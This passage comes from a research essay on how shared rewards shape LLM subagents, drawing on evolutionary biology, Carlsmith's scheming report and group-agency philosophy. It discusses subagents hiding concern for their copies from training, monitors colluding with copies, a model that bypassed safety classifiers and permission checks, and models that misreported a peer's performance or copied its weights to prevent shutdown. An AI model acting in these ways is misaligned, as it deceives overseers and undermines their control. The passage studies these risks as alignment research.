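Here *z*ᵢₖ is the trait of individual *i* in group *k*, and *w*ᵢₖ is its fitness, or number of offspring. *Z*ₖ and *W*ₖ are the group averages, *w̄* is the average fitness of the whole population, and Δ*z̄* is the change in the average trait over one generation. A covariance (Cov) is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The first term is positive if groups with more of the trait have more offspring. The second is negative if, within a typical group, individuals with more of the trait have fewer offspring.

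In training, each episode is a group and each context is an individual. The trait is writing a clarifying note, and fitness is the credit a context receives. Suppose two episodes have four contexts each. In episode A, three contexts write notes and the average score is 0.8. In episode B, one context writes a note and the average score is 0.4.

With equal credit, every context in A gets 0.8 and every context in B gets 0.4. Credit doesn't vary within an episode, so the second term is zero whatever the contexts did. The first term is 0.05. Dividing it by the average credit of 0.6 gives 0.083, so the share of contexts that write notes rises from 50% to about 58%.

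Now suppose each context gets credit for its own work, and a token penalty leaves the contexts that write notes with 0.4 less than the others in their episode. To keep the averages at 0.8 and 0.4, the contexts that write notes in A get 0.7 and the remaining one gets 1.1, while in B those that write notes get 0.1 and the rest get 0.5. The first term is still 0.05, but the second is now −0.075. The share of contexts that write notes falls from 50% to about 46%, even though the episode with more notes scored higher.

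Equal credit therefore removes selection within episodes, and individual credit restores it. This is dangerous when a context can raise its own score at the others' expense. But a difference reward or a counterfactual baseline gives more credit to the contexts that helped the team most, so selection within the episode pushes in the same direction as selection between episodes.

### Hens selected by the cage

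Animal breeders face a similar choice between rewarding individuals and rewarding groups. In 1982 the geneticist William Muir began an experiment with White Leghorn hens, which he reports in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996). Hens in shared cages often injure or kill one another, and farmers commonly trim their beaks to limit the damage. Muir left their beaks intact. He housed each family of hens with the same father in one cage, then selected or rejected the whole family by how the group had done. Each cage held nine birds, according to the review *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

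The share of selected hens that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237, mainly because the hens lived longer. Their average survival time rose from 169 to 348 days, while the laying rate rose from 52% to 68%. Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation.

Muir also kept an unselected line in single-bird cages. Its mortality in the sixth generation was 9.1%, so the selected hens died about as often in shared cages as unselected hens did alone. This comparison doesn't show how unselected hens would have fared in shared cages by then, so changes in care over the years could explain some of the improvement. But a fall in mortality from 68% to 8.8% in four generations is hard to explain without selection.

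Popular accounts often add a second selected line to the experiment. In the introduction to Prosocial World's *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), an interview with Muir, the biologist David Sloan Wilson says Muir also bred a parallel line from the most productive hen in each cage. These hens supposedly became so aggressive that only three of the nine in one cage survived. This part of the story needs better support, because Muir's own summary of the 1996 experiment and the later review list only the family-selected line and the unselected control.

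Other experiments do support the contrast between the two kinds of selection. The review reports that population size in flour beetles and leaf area in *Arabidopsis* plants responded to selection of whole groups but not of individuals. In the interview, Muir says he had earlier selected beetles for surviving on little food in a group, and they evolved to grow faster and eat those that grew more slowly.

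Muir attributes the strong response in hens to the number of animals each one affects. In a group of 16, every animal affects 15 others, so a small reduction in the harm it does to each can matter more than a large improvement in its own performance. The same could be true of subagents whose reports all enter one orchestrator's history, if each report makes the others a little harder to use.

According to the interview, a pig-breeding company also used Muir's approach successfully, but new owners dropped the group-selected lines because those pigs lost fights when mixed with ordinary ones. Subagents that train only with cooperative copies may have a similar weakness when they work with agents from another developer.

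### Does the analogy fit training?

Muir changed his flock by choosing which families would breed. Training instead updates one set of weights, and the contexts of an episode end without leaving offspring. If something in training corresponds to a population, it is the set of outputs that the policy might produce after a given history. A policy that writes a note 30% of the time is like a population in which 30% of the members have a trait, and an update changes that share.

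This version of the analogy has some mathematical support. Biologists use an equation, the *replicator dynamic*, in which an action becomes more common in proportion to how much better it does than average. Emmons and colleagues searched for good shared strategies in their random games with both this equation and a standard optimisation method, and the two found the best solution about equally often. The replicator dynamic also leads to *q* = 1/2 when applied to the two sources. But these were small games in which each action had its own probability. Selection in a flock can only favour hens that exist, while an update to a language model can also change the probability of outputs that no context has yet produced.

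Relatedness also works differently. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, which studies the same problem, lists the conditions that favour group selection: small groups of close relatives, little movement between groups, and no survivors from groups that fail. In the interview, Muir adds that if all the members of a group are clones, selecting individuals is the same as selecting groups. If a clone harms its neighbours, they harm it equally, so its own performance already reflects the damage the trait does.

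Individual credit can fail to produce cooperation even between contexts with the same weights, which look like perfect clones. The example of the notes shows why. Suppose each note adds 0.2 to the episode's average score, as the figures for A and B imply. A model that always writes notes would then average 1.0, and one that never does would average 0.2. If developers compared these two complete versions of the model and kept the one with the higher average, they would keep the one that writes notes, as Muir's point about clones predicts.

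Reinforcement learning with individual credit instead compares one context's own scores with and without a note, given how the other contexts currently behave. With these figures, writing a note lowers the author's score by 0.1 and raises each of the other three contexts' scores by 0.3. Individual credit counts only the author's loss, so training makes notes rarer until the average falls towards 0.2, even though every context runs on the same weights. A shared score credits the author's tokens with the note's whole effect on the team, so notes become more common.

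So shared credit promotes cooperation more than shared weights do, but it does this by removing the conflict between individual and group that made Muir's result remarkable. Muir's selection by cage worked against a harmful tendency his hens already had. A language model might also start with habits that harm a team, such as overstating how certain a finding is, and a shared reward would tend to remove them if they lowered the score. Otherwise, a shared reward mainly selects for coordination, which requires no sacrifice.

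### Unity of purpose

Good coordination between contexts does not settle whether the group has a goal. A similar question arises about organisms, because biologists often explain an animal's behaviour as if the animal were pursuing a goal, usually survival and reproduction. In *Goal Attributions in Biology* (2022), the philosopher of biology Samir Okasha argues that this makes sense only if the animal has *unity of purpose*. Its traits must have evolved because they contribute to one overall goal, and they must not work against each other.

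Some animals partly lack this unity. In one species of fruit fly, a variant of the X chromosome destroys the sperm that carry a Y chromosome. The variant spreads because a larger share of the surviving sperm carry it, but the male produces far fewer viable sperm. An ant infected with a certain parasite climbs a blade of grass every evening, where a sheep may eat it. The parasite needs this to complete its life cycle. A biologist who treats the fly or the ant as a single agent with one goal will misunderstand what happens in these cases.

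According to Okasha, organisms are usually unified because they have evolved ways to suppress internal conflict. One is fair meiosis, which normally gives both copies of a gene an equal chance of getting into a sperm or egg, so a gene does well mainly by helping the whole organism reproduce. Equal credit plays a similar role in training, since a context's outputs are reinforced only when the whole episode earns reward. A token penalty on each context would weaken this unity, much as the X chromosome variant does in the fly. A web page with hidden instructions that divert a subagent from its task would be more like the parasite.

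Okasha's argument concerns organisms and their genes, and he is more cautious about groups. According to a review of his 2018 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, organisms are the main examples of biological agents because they readily show unity of purpose, while genes and groups don't. Members of animal groups often conflict, but when all the contexts in an episode get equal credit, there is little conflict between their rewards, so in this respect the set of contexts is more like an organism than a flock of hens.

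Okasha also requires that an agent's actions tend to further its goals, so the absence of conflict isn't enough. If two subagents each toss a coin to choose between two sources, half the time they will pick the same one and miss the other. Their interests don't conflict, but as a pair they act much less effectively than one agent that could search both. An episode with a good orchestrator and distinct briefs comes much closer to meeting this requirement.

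Even then, the goal an observer ascribes may only explain why certain habits became common. Okasha gives the example of worker honeybees, which eat eggs laid by other workers. A biologist might say that they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead, but a bee's nervous system is too simple for it to want this, so the statement describes the behaviour's evolutionary function, not its immediate cause. Similarly, saying that subagents write clear notes "in order to" help the team answer correctly would fairly summarise what training reinforced. It would leave open whether any context, or the set of them, represents that goal while working.

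## Does a shared reward make a subagent act for results that come after it ends?

A subagent usually stops before the final answer exists. The local-history subagent, for example, returns its report and its context closes before the orchestrator compares the dates and answers. Even so, a shared reward reinforces the subagent's outputs according to what the orchestrator later does with them.

A shared reward can train a subagent on results that come after it ends, because the software applies the advantage to the subagent's saved text. Suppose the subagent can add a page number to its report. This doesn't help its own search, but it lets the orchestrator open the page and check the date. If episodes succeed 80% of the time with a page number and 60% without one, and half the reports include one, the average score is 0.7. Reports with a page number then get an average advantage of +0.1, and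 reports without one get −0.1. Training therefore makes page numbers more common, although the check that made them useful never appears in any subagent's history.

The delay doesn't weaken this effect in most of the designs that train subagents. Basic reinforcement learning credits each action with its *return*, which Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay on the motives that training might produce, defines as the sum of discounted future rewards:

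*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + …

If the only reward comes at the end and the discount γ is 1, every action has the same return, however early it comes. If γ were 0.999 per token, an output 2,000 tokens before the end would get only about 14% of the credit. GRPO gives every token in an episode the same advantage, so a report written an hour before the answer gets the same advantage as one written a minute before.

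A shared reward does not train frozen subagents to act for results that come after they end. *R²Orch* (2026), for example, trains a director and freezes its workers, so only the director's actions contribute to the gradient.

Scoring each subtask by itself weakens or removes a subagent's incentive to act for later results. A judge that only checks whether the report gives the right year will score it the same with or without a page number. Under M-GRPO's mixed reward, where the final answer has a weight of 0.4, the advantage of including the page number shrinks from 0.2 to 0.08. Designers can also divide credit within one chain of contexts. *Experience-Handoff Reinforcement Learning for Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) trains the first attempt at a task on its own reward, but scores the note it leaves by the reward of the later attempt that uses it.

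### Carlsmith's two concepts of an episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) asks whether an AI might behave well during training in order to gain power later. The report defines an episode as the period over which training actively pressures the model to optimise. An AI that behaved well for this reason would have a *beyond-episode goal*, one that extends past that period. The goal might arise by itself and then give the model a reason to do well in training, or training might produce the goal because it motivates the model to do well.

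Carlsmith's *Two concepts of an "episode"* distinguishes the *incentivised episode* from the *intuitive episode*. The incentivised episode starts when the model acts and covers the period whose results training actively punishes the model for not optimising. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, this episode can't last longer than six months, because no update depends on anything that happens after July 1, and it may be much shorter. The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit that developers choose to reward at its end, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user.

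Training doesn't directly pressure a model to care about results after the incentivised episode, but the model may still learn a longer-term goal. Carlsmith imagines a model rewarded for the gold coins it collects within ten minutes. It might learn to maximise gold coins over all time, perhaps because that goal is simpler. However, training wouldn't punish a model for ignoring everything after the ten minutes.

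The boundary is not always this clear. A model with the simpler, longer-term goal might even collect more coins within the ten minutes, because the simpler goal frees up resources for collecting them. Carlsmith would still call it a beyond-episode goal, because later consequences don't affect the updates, but he admits that a precise definition is tricky. One reader objected that the concept is confused, and that some conclusions treat something as impossible by definition when it is at most rare.

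A judge could also reward a subagent for including page numbers because it expects the orchestrator to need them. Carlsmith excludes influence through predictions, so if that judge's score is the subagent's only reward, the subagent's incentivised episode ends with its report. Training still favours including page numbers, as it would under a shared reward.

Carlsmith's example of a daily prisoner's dilemma shows that the choice training favours depends on where the episode ends. Each day, an agent can take 1 point for itself or give 10 points to the next day's agent. If each day is a separate episode, taking the point always earns 1 more, whatever the previous agent did. Krueger and colleagues tested simple agents in a similar set-up in 2020, and Carlsmith reports that agents trained with a basic policy-gradient method, from the same family as GRPO, learned to take the point. Now suppose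 two contexts replace the two days, and both train on the sum of their points. Giving then adds 10 to the shared reward and taking adds only 1, so training favours giving.

An algorithm's details can also extend the incentivised episode. In the same study, a method called Q-learning sometimes learned to cooperate almost 90% of the time, although it ignored rewards from future days. Carlsmith thinks this happened because Q-learning estimates an action's value from the average reward that followed it in the past, and cooperative agents had more days that began with a gift. He adds that selection among whole models can also favour giving up reward in one episode for more in later ones, though this pressure may be much weaker than that from direct updates.

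### Beyond the context but within the episode

Carlsmith's definition concerns a stretch of time. With parallel subagents, we also have to ask which contexts' results affect the update. Some results outside a subagent's context still belong to its episode, such as the orchestrator's answer. Results from a rival attempt at the same question, or from another user's request, don't belong to it, even if they occur at the same moment.

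Redwood Research defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current action. An episode can therefore span several transcripts. One transcript can also contain two episodes, for instance if developers train a model to confess to cheating and reward the confession separately from the original work.

A subagent's transcript has its own beginning and end, so a developer might easily mistake it for the whole episode. Under a shared reward, the transcript would be an intuitive episode shorter than the incentivised one. Carlsmith warns of a similar mistake about language models trained to predict text. Their training also favours internal processing that helps with later tokens, even though each prediction looks like a separate task.

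A subagent's goal of helping the user get a correct answer therefore concerns results that come after its own context ends but within the same episode. A shared reward can favour this goal directly, without any scheming by the subagent. It gives no such support to a goal of raising the scores of instances in other episodes. If a context could turn another attempt in its group from a failure into a success, GRPO would even discourage this slightly, because the extra success would raise the group's average.

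### Four dispositions that can look the same

A subagent that writes good reports in training might have any of four dispositions:

| Disposition | What the subagent tends to report or do | When it differs from the disposition above it |
|---|---|---|
| Do the assigned subtask | What the brief asks for | |
| Serve the final answer | Whatever helps the orchestrator answer the user correctly | The brief is mistaken or incomplete |
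| Raise the episode's score | Whatever leads to an answer the grader accepts | The grader is wrong or easy to fool |
| Help other instances of the same model | Whatever helps contexts with the same weights, in this episode or elsewhere | Helping an outside instance costs the episode something |

All four can lead to the same report and the same advantage if the brief is sound, the grader is right and the subagent has no contact with other episodes. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post about predicting an AI's motives from the behaviour that training selects, warns that motives producing nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment.

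A subagent might be disposed to do its subtask as written, to help make the final answer correct, or to raise the score. Training can distinguish these dispositions only in situations where they lead to different outputs with different scores. When a brief is mistaken, doing the subtask as written can differ from helping to make the final answer correct. When the grader's stored answer is wrong, a correct final answer can score lower than one that matches the stored answer, so training favours the disposition to raise the score.

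Distinguishing the last two dispositions requires episodes that affect each other. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* gives the example of a model that cheats on a task and then gets a separate reward for an honest confession. If the model cares about reward for all instances with its weights, it may hide the cheat to keep developers from fixing the loophole, even though it will score worse on the confession. According to the post, developers are also likely to train several instances on one codebase and score each subtask separately. A model that helped another instance would then lose some of its own reward.

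A shared reward removes that disadvantage within a team, as it did for the clarifying notes. But when every teammate runs on the same weights, a subagent that helps its teammates earns the same reward as one that helps only its copies. Developers could tell the two apart by including other models in the team, because a subagent that helped only its copies would then score worse than one that helped every teammate.

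### A brief that rests on a mistake

Suppose the orchestrator tells the local-history subagent, in effect, "The user wants the year the bridge opened to traffic. It opened on the day of the ceremony, so find the ceremony's date." The subagent finds that the ceremony took place in 1932, but that cars had been crossing the bridge since the previous autumn.

A subagent that only does its subtask returns 1932. One that tries to improve the final answer also reports that the brief is wrong and that traffic began in 1931. One that tries to raise the score will usually report this too, but if training has taught it that the grader accepts whatever year the local history gives for the ceremony, it will leave out the correction.

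A subagent that helps other instances will probably correct the date too, since the orchestrator is one of them. To see a difference, suppose subagents must also record faulty briefs in a log that developers use to retrain the orchestrator. A subagent that protects its copies from retraining might correct the date in its report but leave the log blank. The score won't reflect this unless the grader checks the log.

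Suppose the subagent corrects the brief half the time, and episodes succeed 90% of the time when it does and 40% when it doesn't. With a shared reward, a correction gets +0.25 on average and an uncorrected report gets −0.25. A judge that compares the report only with the brief might mark the correction down as irrelevant. With M-GRPO's weights, the correction gains 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 through the final answer, so training still favours it unless the judge marks it down by more than 0.4.

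A correction may also require extra tokens. SELFCEST subtracts up to 0.2 from the shared reward if its longest clone exceeds 512 tokens. Under Li and colleagues' formula, the penalty is about 0.08 if the longest clone reaches 768 tokens. If that clone needed the extra tokens for its correction, the correction would have to raise the chance of success by more than 8 percentage points to be worth reinforcing.

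None of this requires the subagent to have the final answer as its goal. As with exact dates in Hi-Lo, a simple habit would be enough, in this case mentioning anything that contradicts the brief. So a shared reward selects a subagent's outputs for their later results, but it can do this without making the subagent represent those results.

### What might carry over to deployment

In deployment, there is usually no grader and no update. A subagent disposed to do its assigned subtask can keep following its brief. This makes it fairly predictable, but it will pass on any mistake the orchestrator makes.

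A subagent that works toward the final answer can catch such mistakes, but it may also go further than its instructions allow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring of internal use found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases in which it launched subagents with permission checks disabled. These made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an independent goal. The cases are consistent with a disposition to get the task done, but they don't show that a shared reward produced it.

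It is harder to predict what a subagent that seeks a high score would do when there is no score. Redwood Research calls this ambiguous but thinks such an AI might plausibly act as if it were still in training. Developers might also continue to train it during deployment. Its behaviour would then depend on how long it thinks its episode is. It would have little opportunity to carry out a harmful plan if it expected a score after one small task, and far more if it treated the whole deployment as a single episode.

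This matters when developers use one instance to monitor another. Redwood Research argues that a monitor seeking reward on its own episode probably wouldn't collude with a misbehaving copy, because it gains by reporting what it sees and gains nothing from the copy's reward. That argument depends on the two having separate rewards. If the monitor trained as a subagent on the same score as the orchestrator, reporting the orchestrator's misbehaviour could lower the monitor's own reward. A subagent that checks others should therefore be rewarded for checking accurately, whether or not the team succeeds.

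Helping other instances could cause the most trouble outside training, because those instances may work for people with opposing interests. If two companies negotiate through instances of the same model, an instance that favoured the other might reveal the most its own client would pay. In training with isolated episodes, the same disposition might have led only to good teamwork.

*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* suggests that early in reinforcement learning, this concern for others may lead a reward-seeking model to care about reward for all its instances, because its training text refers to AI models by a single name and developers often train one persona into all of them. Training in which episodes affect one another could then narrow this concern to the current episode, or teach the model to hide its wider concern so that training doesn't change it. The post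 tentatively estimates a 55% chance that near-future AIs that seek reward will care only about the current episode, a 25% chance that they will hide a wider concern and a 20% chance that they will have one without hiding it.

### Do models favour copies of themselves?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 give mixed results. In *The AI in the Mirror* (2025), models played a repeated public goods game, in which players choose how much to contribute to a common pot. Telling models that they were playing against themselves changed their contributions by at most 4 points. Except for Llama 4, models told to value the common good contributed less when they thought they were facing themselves, while models told to be selfish contributed more. A general loyalty to copies should have raised contributions in both cases.

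In other experiments, models grade answers. These are relevant to subagents because an orchestrator may have to weigh reports from its own copies against other evidence. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges preferred their own outputs more strongly when they recognised them. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, but explicit labels of "self" and "other" did affect scores.

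Labels don't always increase judges' bias towards their own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answer more favourably than outside judges did, even when it didn't know which model had written it. Revealing the names reduced the bias by about 8%. This suggests that the judges favour answers similar to what they would write, which needn't involve any concern for the model that wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labelled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of 10, while the older Haiku 4.5 showed a clearer bias.

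*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested for behavior closer to loyalty. All eight models evaluated sometimes protected another AI from shutdown without being told to, for example by misreporting its performance or copying its weights to another server. Rates of this behavior reached 99% in some conditions and were higher when the other AI had been cooperative.

A later replication, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, confirmed the general pattern in five models. In four models, it also replaced the AI facing shutdown with a human employee facing dismissal, and found no significant difference in how often the models protected the human and the AI. With about 50 runs per condition, it might have missed a small difference, but the result counts against explaining the behaviour as loyalty specifically to AIs. These experiments depended on a described history of working together,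 and the peer was another AI agent, so they don't show how a model treats an exact copy of itself.

None of these experiments varied how the models were rewarded in training, so they can't show whether a shared reward makes models favour their copies. To test this, researchers could train two versions of one model on the same team tasks, one with a shared score and one with a score for each subtask. They could then give each version a new task where helping an outsider to its team would harm its own user, and vary whether the outsider was a copy, a different model or a person. If the shared reward had taught only teamwork, neither version should favour the copy.

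## Can training produce a collective goal that no single context represents?

The example of the grader with the faulty reference work helps test the claim that a shared reward can select for collective goals. Suppose the reference work always dates a bridge by its official ceremony, so it lists the example bridge under 1932, and after long training the system also answers 1932. Whether the system has a collective goal of agreeing with the reference work depends on what inside the system produces that answer.

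### Where the goal could be

The orchestrator itself may represent the goal. Training could lead it to write in its plan that answer keys usually use the ceremony's date, and to tell every subagent to look for that date. The subagents then follow their briefs. Anyone who reads the orchestrator's history will find the goal there, so it isn't a collective goal, even though four contexts carry it out.

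A tendency that all the contexts get from their shared weights may instead have an effect only when they all act on it. Suppose each of the three sources describes the 1932 ceremony at length and mentions the 1931 opening to traffic in passing, and each subagent tends to leave out such passing details. If only one subagent does this, the other two still report 1931 and the orchestrator can sort out the difference, but if all three do, the orchestrator receives only 1932. If each subagent independently omits the traffic date 90% of the time, all three omit it in 0.9³, or 73%, of episodes. If one omitted it 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, the figure would be 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.9%.

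The goal may also appear only in the pattern of roles, messages and shared files. Suppose subagents have to date 200 bridges from a shared list of sources. Some add sources, one deletes any source that disagrees with most of the others, and the rest search only the sources that remain. If popular sources tend to date a bridge by its opening ceremony, the list gradually loses those that date it by when it opened to traffic. Each role's habit is sensible by itself, and the roles could even run on different weights. If an engineer removed the list, the system would give traffic dates more often, although no context's weights had changed.

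Only the shared tendency and the pattern of organisation are candidates for a collective goal, and some philosophers would accept them in principle. *A Simple Logic of Cohesive Group Agency* (2025) takes up the philosopher Miller's argument that people can act together towards a goal without a shared intention, so a group can be directed at a collective goal without being collectively aware of it. The paper therefore bases group agency on the ties within a group, which would suit the contexts that edit the list. But some members can know about a goal even when the group isn't collectively aware of it, so this condition is weaker than requiring that no single context represents the goal. A formal logic also can't show that any trained system has such a goal.

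### A conclusion that every subagent rejects

List and Pettit's case for group agents relies on a problem with voting called the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three subagents examine an old newspaper article. It shows that the bridge opened to traffic in 1931 only if three things are true: the article dates from 1931, it describes this bridge and not the railway bridge beside it, and by "opened" it means opened to traffic. Each subagent has checked different background material, and each rejects a different premise:

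| | Article is from 1931 | It describes this bridge | "Opened" means to traffic | So it proves 1931 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subagent A | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Subagent B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Subagent C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The subagents accept each premise by two votes to one, and together the premises imply that the article proves 1931. But all three subagents reject that conclusion. A program that takes a majority vote on every question, including the conclusion, therefore gets contradictory results. It can avoid the contradiction by taking votes only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them, but then it accepts a conclusion that no subagent believes.

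This can happen only if the subagents differ in more than one way. Suppose they differ only in how sceptical they are, so that a more sceptical one rejects everything a less sceptical one rejects. The subagent in the middle is then in the majority on every question, so the group's judgments match its own and can't contradict one another. Copies of one model that read the same material may differ in roughly this way. Subagents with different sources are more likely to produce a dilemma.

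It is rare for all three subagents to reject a conclusion that the vote on the premises supports. If all three premises are true and each subagent independently accepts each one 80% of the time, this happens in only about 1.3% of cases. In about 20% of cases, at least two subagents reject the conclusion that the vote supports. These differences are mostly useful, because the vote on the premises reaches the right conclusion 72% of the time, compared with 52% for a direct vote on the conclusion. If exactly one premise is false, the direct vote does slightly better, at 96% against 92%. A shared reward could therefore favour voting on the premises when the conclusion is true often enough, and so favour a system whose judgments differ from those of its members.

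*What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* describes a "fuzzy" version, in which members are silent on some questions instead of disagreeing. Two subagents might favour 1931 for different reasons, and one might have no view on the other's reason. The majority then supports an answer even though no single reason for it has majority support. This may be more common in search teams, since each subagent reports mainly on its own source.

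The same paper tests List and Pettit's argument on the US Supreme Court, whose judges publish their reasons as well as their votes. A decision becomes a precedent when later courts follow its reasons in similar cases. If the Court had a mind of its own, later courts should give its stated premises the same weight whether a majority or a minority of the judges accepted them. In every dilemma identified so far, the side that most judges favoured won the case, and the result was clear. But legal scholars who tracked these decisions consistently found them confusing as precedents. The paper concludes that the dilemma is a problem for the design of institutions, not evidence of group minds.

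This counts against treating the Court as a rational agent, but it applies only partly to subagents. The Court lets the vote on the outcome decide the case, so it doesn't act on a result that most of its members oppose. A program that votes on the premises would act on such a result. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig explains group decisions without group minds by supposing that each member intends to support whatever the majority favours. That works for judges, who understand the voting rule, but a subagent with a short brief may not know there will be a vote. Someone who shares Ludwig's general view could still point out that the nine verdicts on the premises and the counting rule fully explain the output.

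Which part of the system holds the conclusion depends on which part counts the verdicts. If the orchestrator reads them, works out that the article proves 1931 and answers with that date, the conclusion is in its own history and guides its action, so the judgment is the orchestrator's, though the evidence came from other contexts. If ordinary code counts the votes and prints 1931, the conclusion exists only as a stored value. The code has no goal that the value serves and would print any other value in the same way. So the group can have a conclusion that no agent among its parts holds only if code does the counting, and only until the software pastes the result into another context that accepts it.

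### From judgments to goals

A vote settles what a group accepts at one moment, while a goal has to guide action over time and lead to new means when the old ones fail. Subagents could use the same kind of vote to decide what to do. For example, a majority might accept each of three premises that together imply skipping an archive, even though every subagent rejects one of them and so would search it. The system would then do something that none of its members favoured. But if the archive's documents turned up on another website, the vote wouldn't lead the system to avoid them there. We would need evidence that the system kept avoiding the documents as conditions changed before calling this a goal.

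Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, make this requirement precise. They call a group a collective agent if we can predict its behaviour by treating its joint actions as rational and directed at a goal. The prediction must also hold after an intervention, meaning a deliberate change to some part of the system. Anything could count as pursuing a goal that every outcome satisfies equally, so they also require a *non-trivial* agent to act differently under at least two settings of the rest of the system.

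Jørgensen and colleagues' main example is a learning system with two parts. The *critic* predicts the reward for each possible action as accurately as it can, and the *actor* picks the action with the highest prediction. Neither part maximises the real reward. Suppose action 0 leads to a certain state 20% of the time and action 1 leads to it 70% of the time. That state brings a reward 90% of the time, and the other state does so 10% of the time. The critic predicts 0.26 for action 0 and 0.66 for action 1, so the actor chooses action 1. If an engineer swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.74 and 0.34, and the actor switches to action 0. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that a simpler model, with one agent that maximises the real reward, gives the same behaviour under all such changes.

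So a pair can pursue a goal that neither part pursues. But the parts of this pair still represent most of what the goal requires. The critic predicts the reward accurately and the actor prefers whatever the critic rates highly, so the critic has something like beliefs and the actor has something like desires. The proof also assumes that both parts respond perfectly to each other, which subagents with partial information can't be expected to do.

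Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated votes on pollution limits in five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. They changed how much individual citizens favoured pollution, then tried to predict the new limits by treating each country as one agent with its own preferences. Compared with assuming that nothing had changed, this method reduced the prediction error by 95.0% when each country chose the level with the greatest total benefit to its citizens, and by 88.6% when each country took the median vote. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, the predictions were 9.3% worse than the baseline. The same citizens therefore formed something much more like a single agent under some rules than under others, and the same may be true of subagents whose votes a program counts. But the countries' preferences here are fairly direct summaries of what their citizens want, so the example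 doesn't show a collective goal arising independently of its members' goals.

### The argument from selection

Nothing so far involves training. The argument that training can produce a collective goal has four premises:

1. The reward depends only on the joint result of the episode.
2. Updates strengthen whatever habits in each context raise that reward, given what the other contexts do.
3. Some combinations of these habits steer the joint result towards one end under a wide range of conditions.
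4. The habits can do this without any context representing that end.

If all four hold, training can produce a set of contexts that reliably pursues an end none of them represents.

The argument assumes that the reward depends only on the joint result. This is nearly true of WideSeek-R1, but not of M-GRPO, which also scores each subagent's own work. In Agent Swarm, the subagents are frozen, so the argument doesn't apply to them. Even where the assumption holds, the argument also requires the grader to reward something other than what the user asked for. If the grader rewards only correct answers, training favours the goal already in the orchestrator's history, and an observer has no reason to ascribe a further goal to the set of agents.

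*Updates strengthen habits that raise the reward.* This is true on average, but the effect may be too weak at first to establish a habit that raises the reward only when other subagents share it. Suppose the grader accepts only 1932, and the system answers 1932 only if all three subagents leave out the traffic date. If each does so with probability *p*, one subagent's omission leads to success only when the other two also omit the date, which has probability *p*². At *p* = 0.1, that is 1%, and 99% of groups of eight episodes contain no success, so they give GRPO no learning signal. At *p* = 0.5, it is 25%, and only about a third of the groups contain no success.

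A harmful combination is therefore most likely to develop from a habit that is already common. Leaving out passing remarks could become common for an unrelated reason, such as a penalty on long reports. The combination would also develop faster if each omission by itself made the orchestrator a little more likely to answer 1932, so that all three weren't needed.

Zeng and colleagues' generator and evaluator learned to spread long answers over two turns, a behaviour that required each to develop habits that depended on the other's. The goal of solving the mathematics problem, which is in their instructions, explains this behaviour, although an observer could also predict it by ascribing to the pair a goal of getting more room to work. The experiment shows that a shared score can produce interdependent habits without anyone asking for them.

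*The combination steers towards one end under a wide range of conditions.* This is the hardest premise to support. Three subagents that leave out passing remarks will produce 1932 from the sources described above, but not if a source gives a long account of the first car to cross the bridge. Their habits would not correct for that source, so their combined tendency looks more like a bias than a goal. The contexts that edit the list of sources support the premise better. The editor will tend to delete any new source that favours the traffic date, because it disagrees with most of the others. This feedback brings the system back towards the ceremony's date. It would fail if most of the sources favoured the traffic date, so the system appears to have a goal only in its usual surroundings.

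The claim that no context represents the end becomes less plausible as the end gets more specific. Ordinary habits can reproduce a regular error, such as always dating a bridge by its ceremony, but not a misprint in the reference work, unless the misprint is also in the sources. To match a whole collection of irregular errors, the system must store information about them somewhere, most likely in the weights. Every context would then have access to the contents of the reference work, even if they never appeared in its transcript. This wouldn't yet amount to representing agreement with the reference work as a goal. But researchers would have to examine the model's internal activity before claiming that no context represented that goal, because its absence from the transcripts isn't enough evidence.

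The argument also doesn't settle whether training would produce scattered habits before it produced an orchestrator that represents the goal. An orchestrator that has learned what the grader rewards can adapt its briefs to unfamiliar bridges and missing sources, so it may score better than a collection of fixed habits. I expect scattered habits mainly when no context has enough information to infer what earns reward, or when the grader's error is too small for any context to detect. This is a guess, since none of the training experiments described so far tested for either outcome.

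Existing studies of groups give only indirect support. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared single agents with groups on 12 tasks, two in software and ten in consultancy, in which business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The groups achieved better business outcomes but followed the guidelines less closely. So a group can behave differently from one of its members working alone, as we would expect if collective goals existed. But the business goals were part of the tasks, and the difference could also arise because the groups lost sight of the guidelines while dividing up the work. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) measures how far a group's behaviour goes beyond that of its parts, and concludes that more work is needed to establish when this happens.

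### Objections to collective goals

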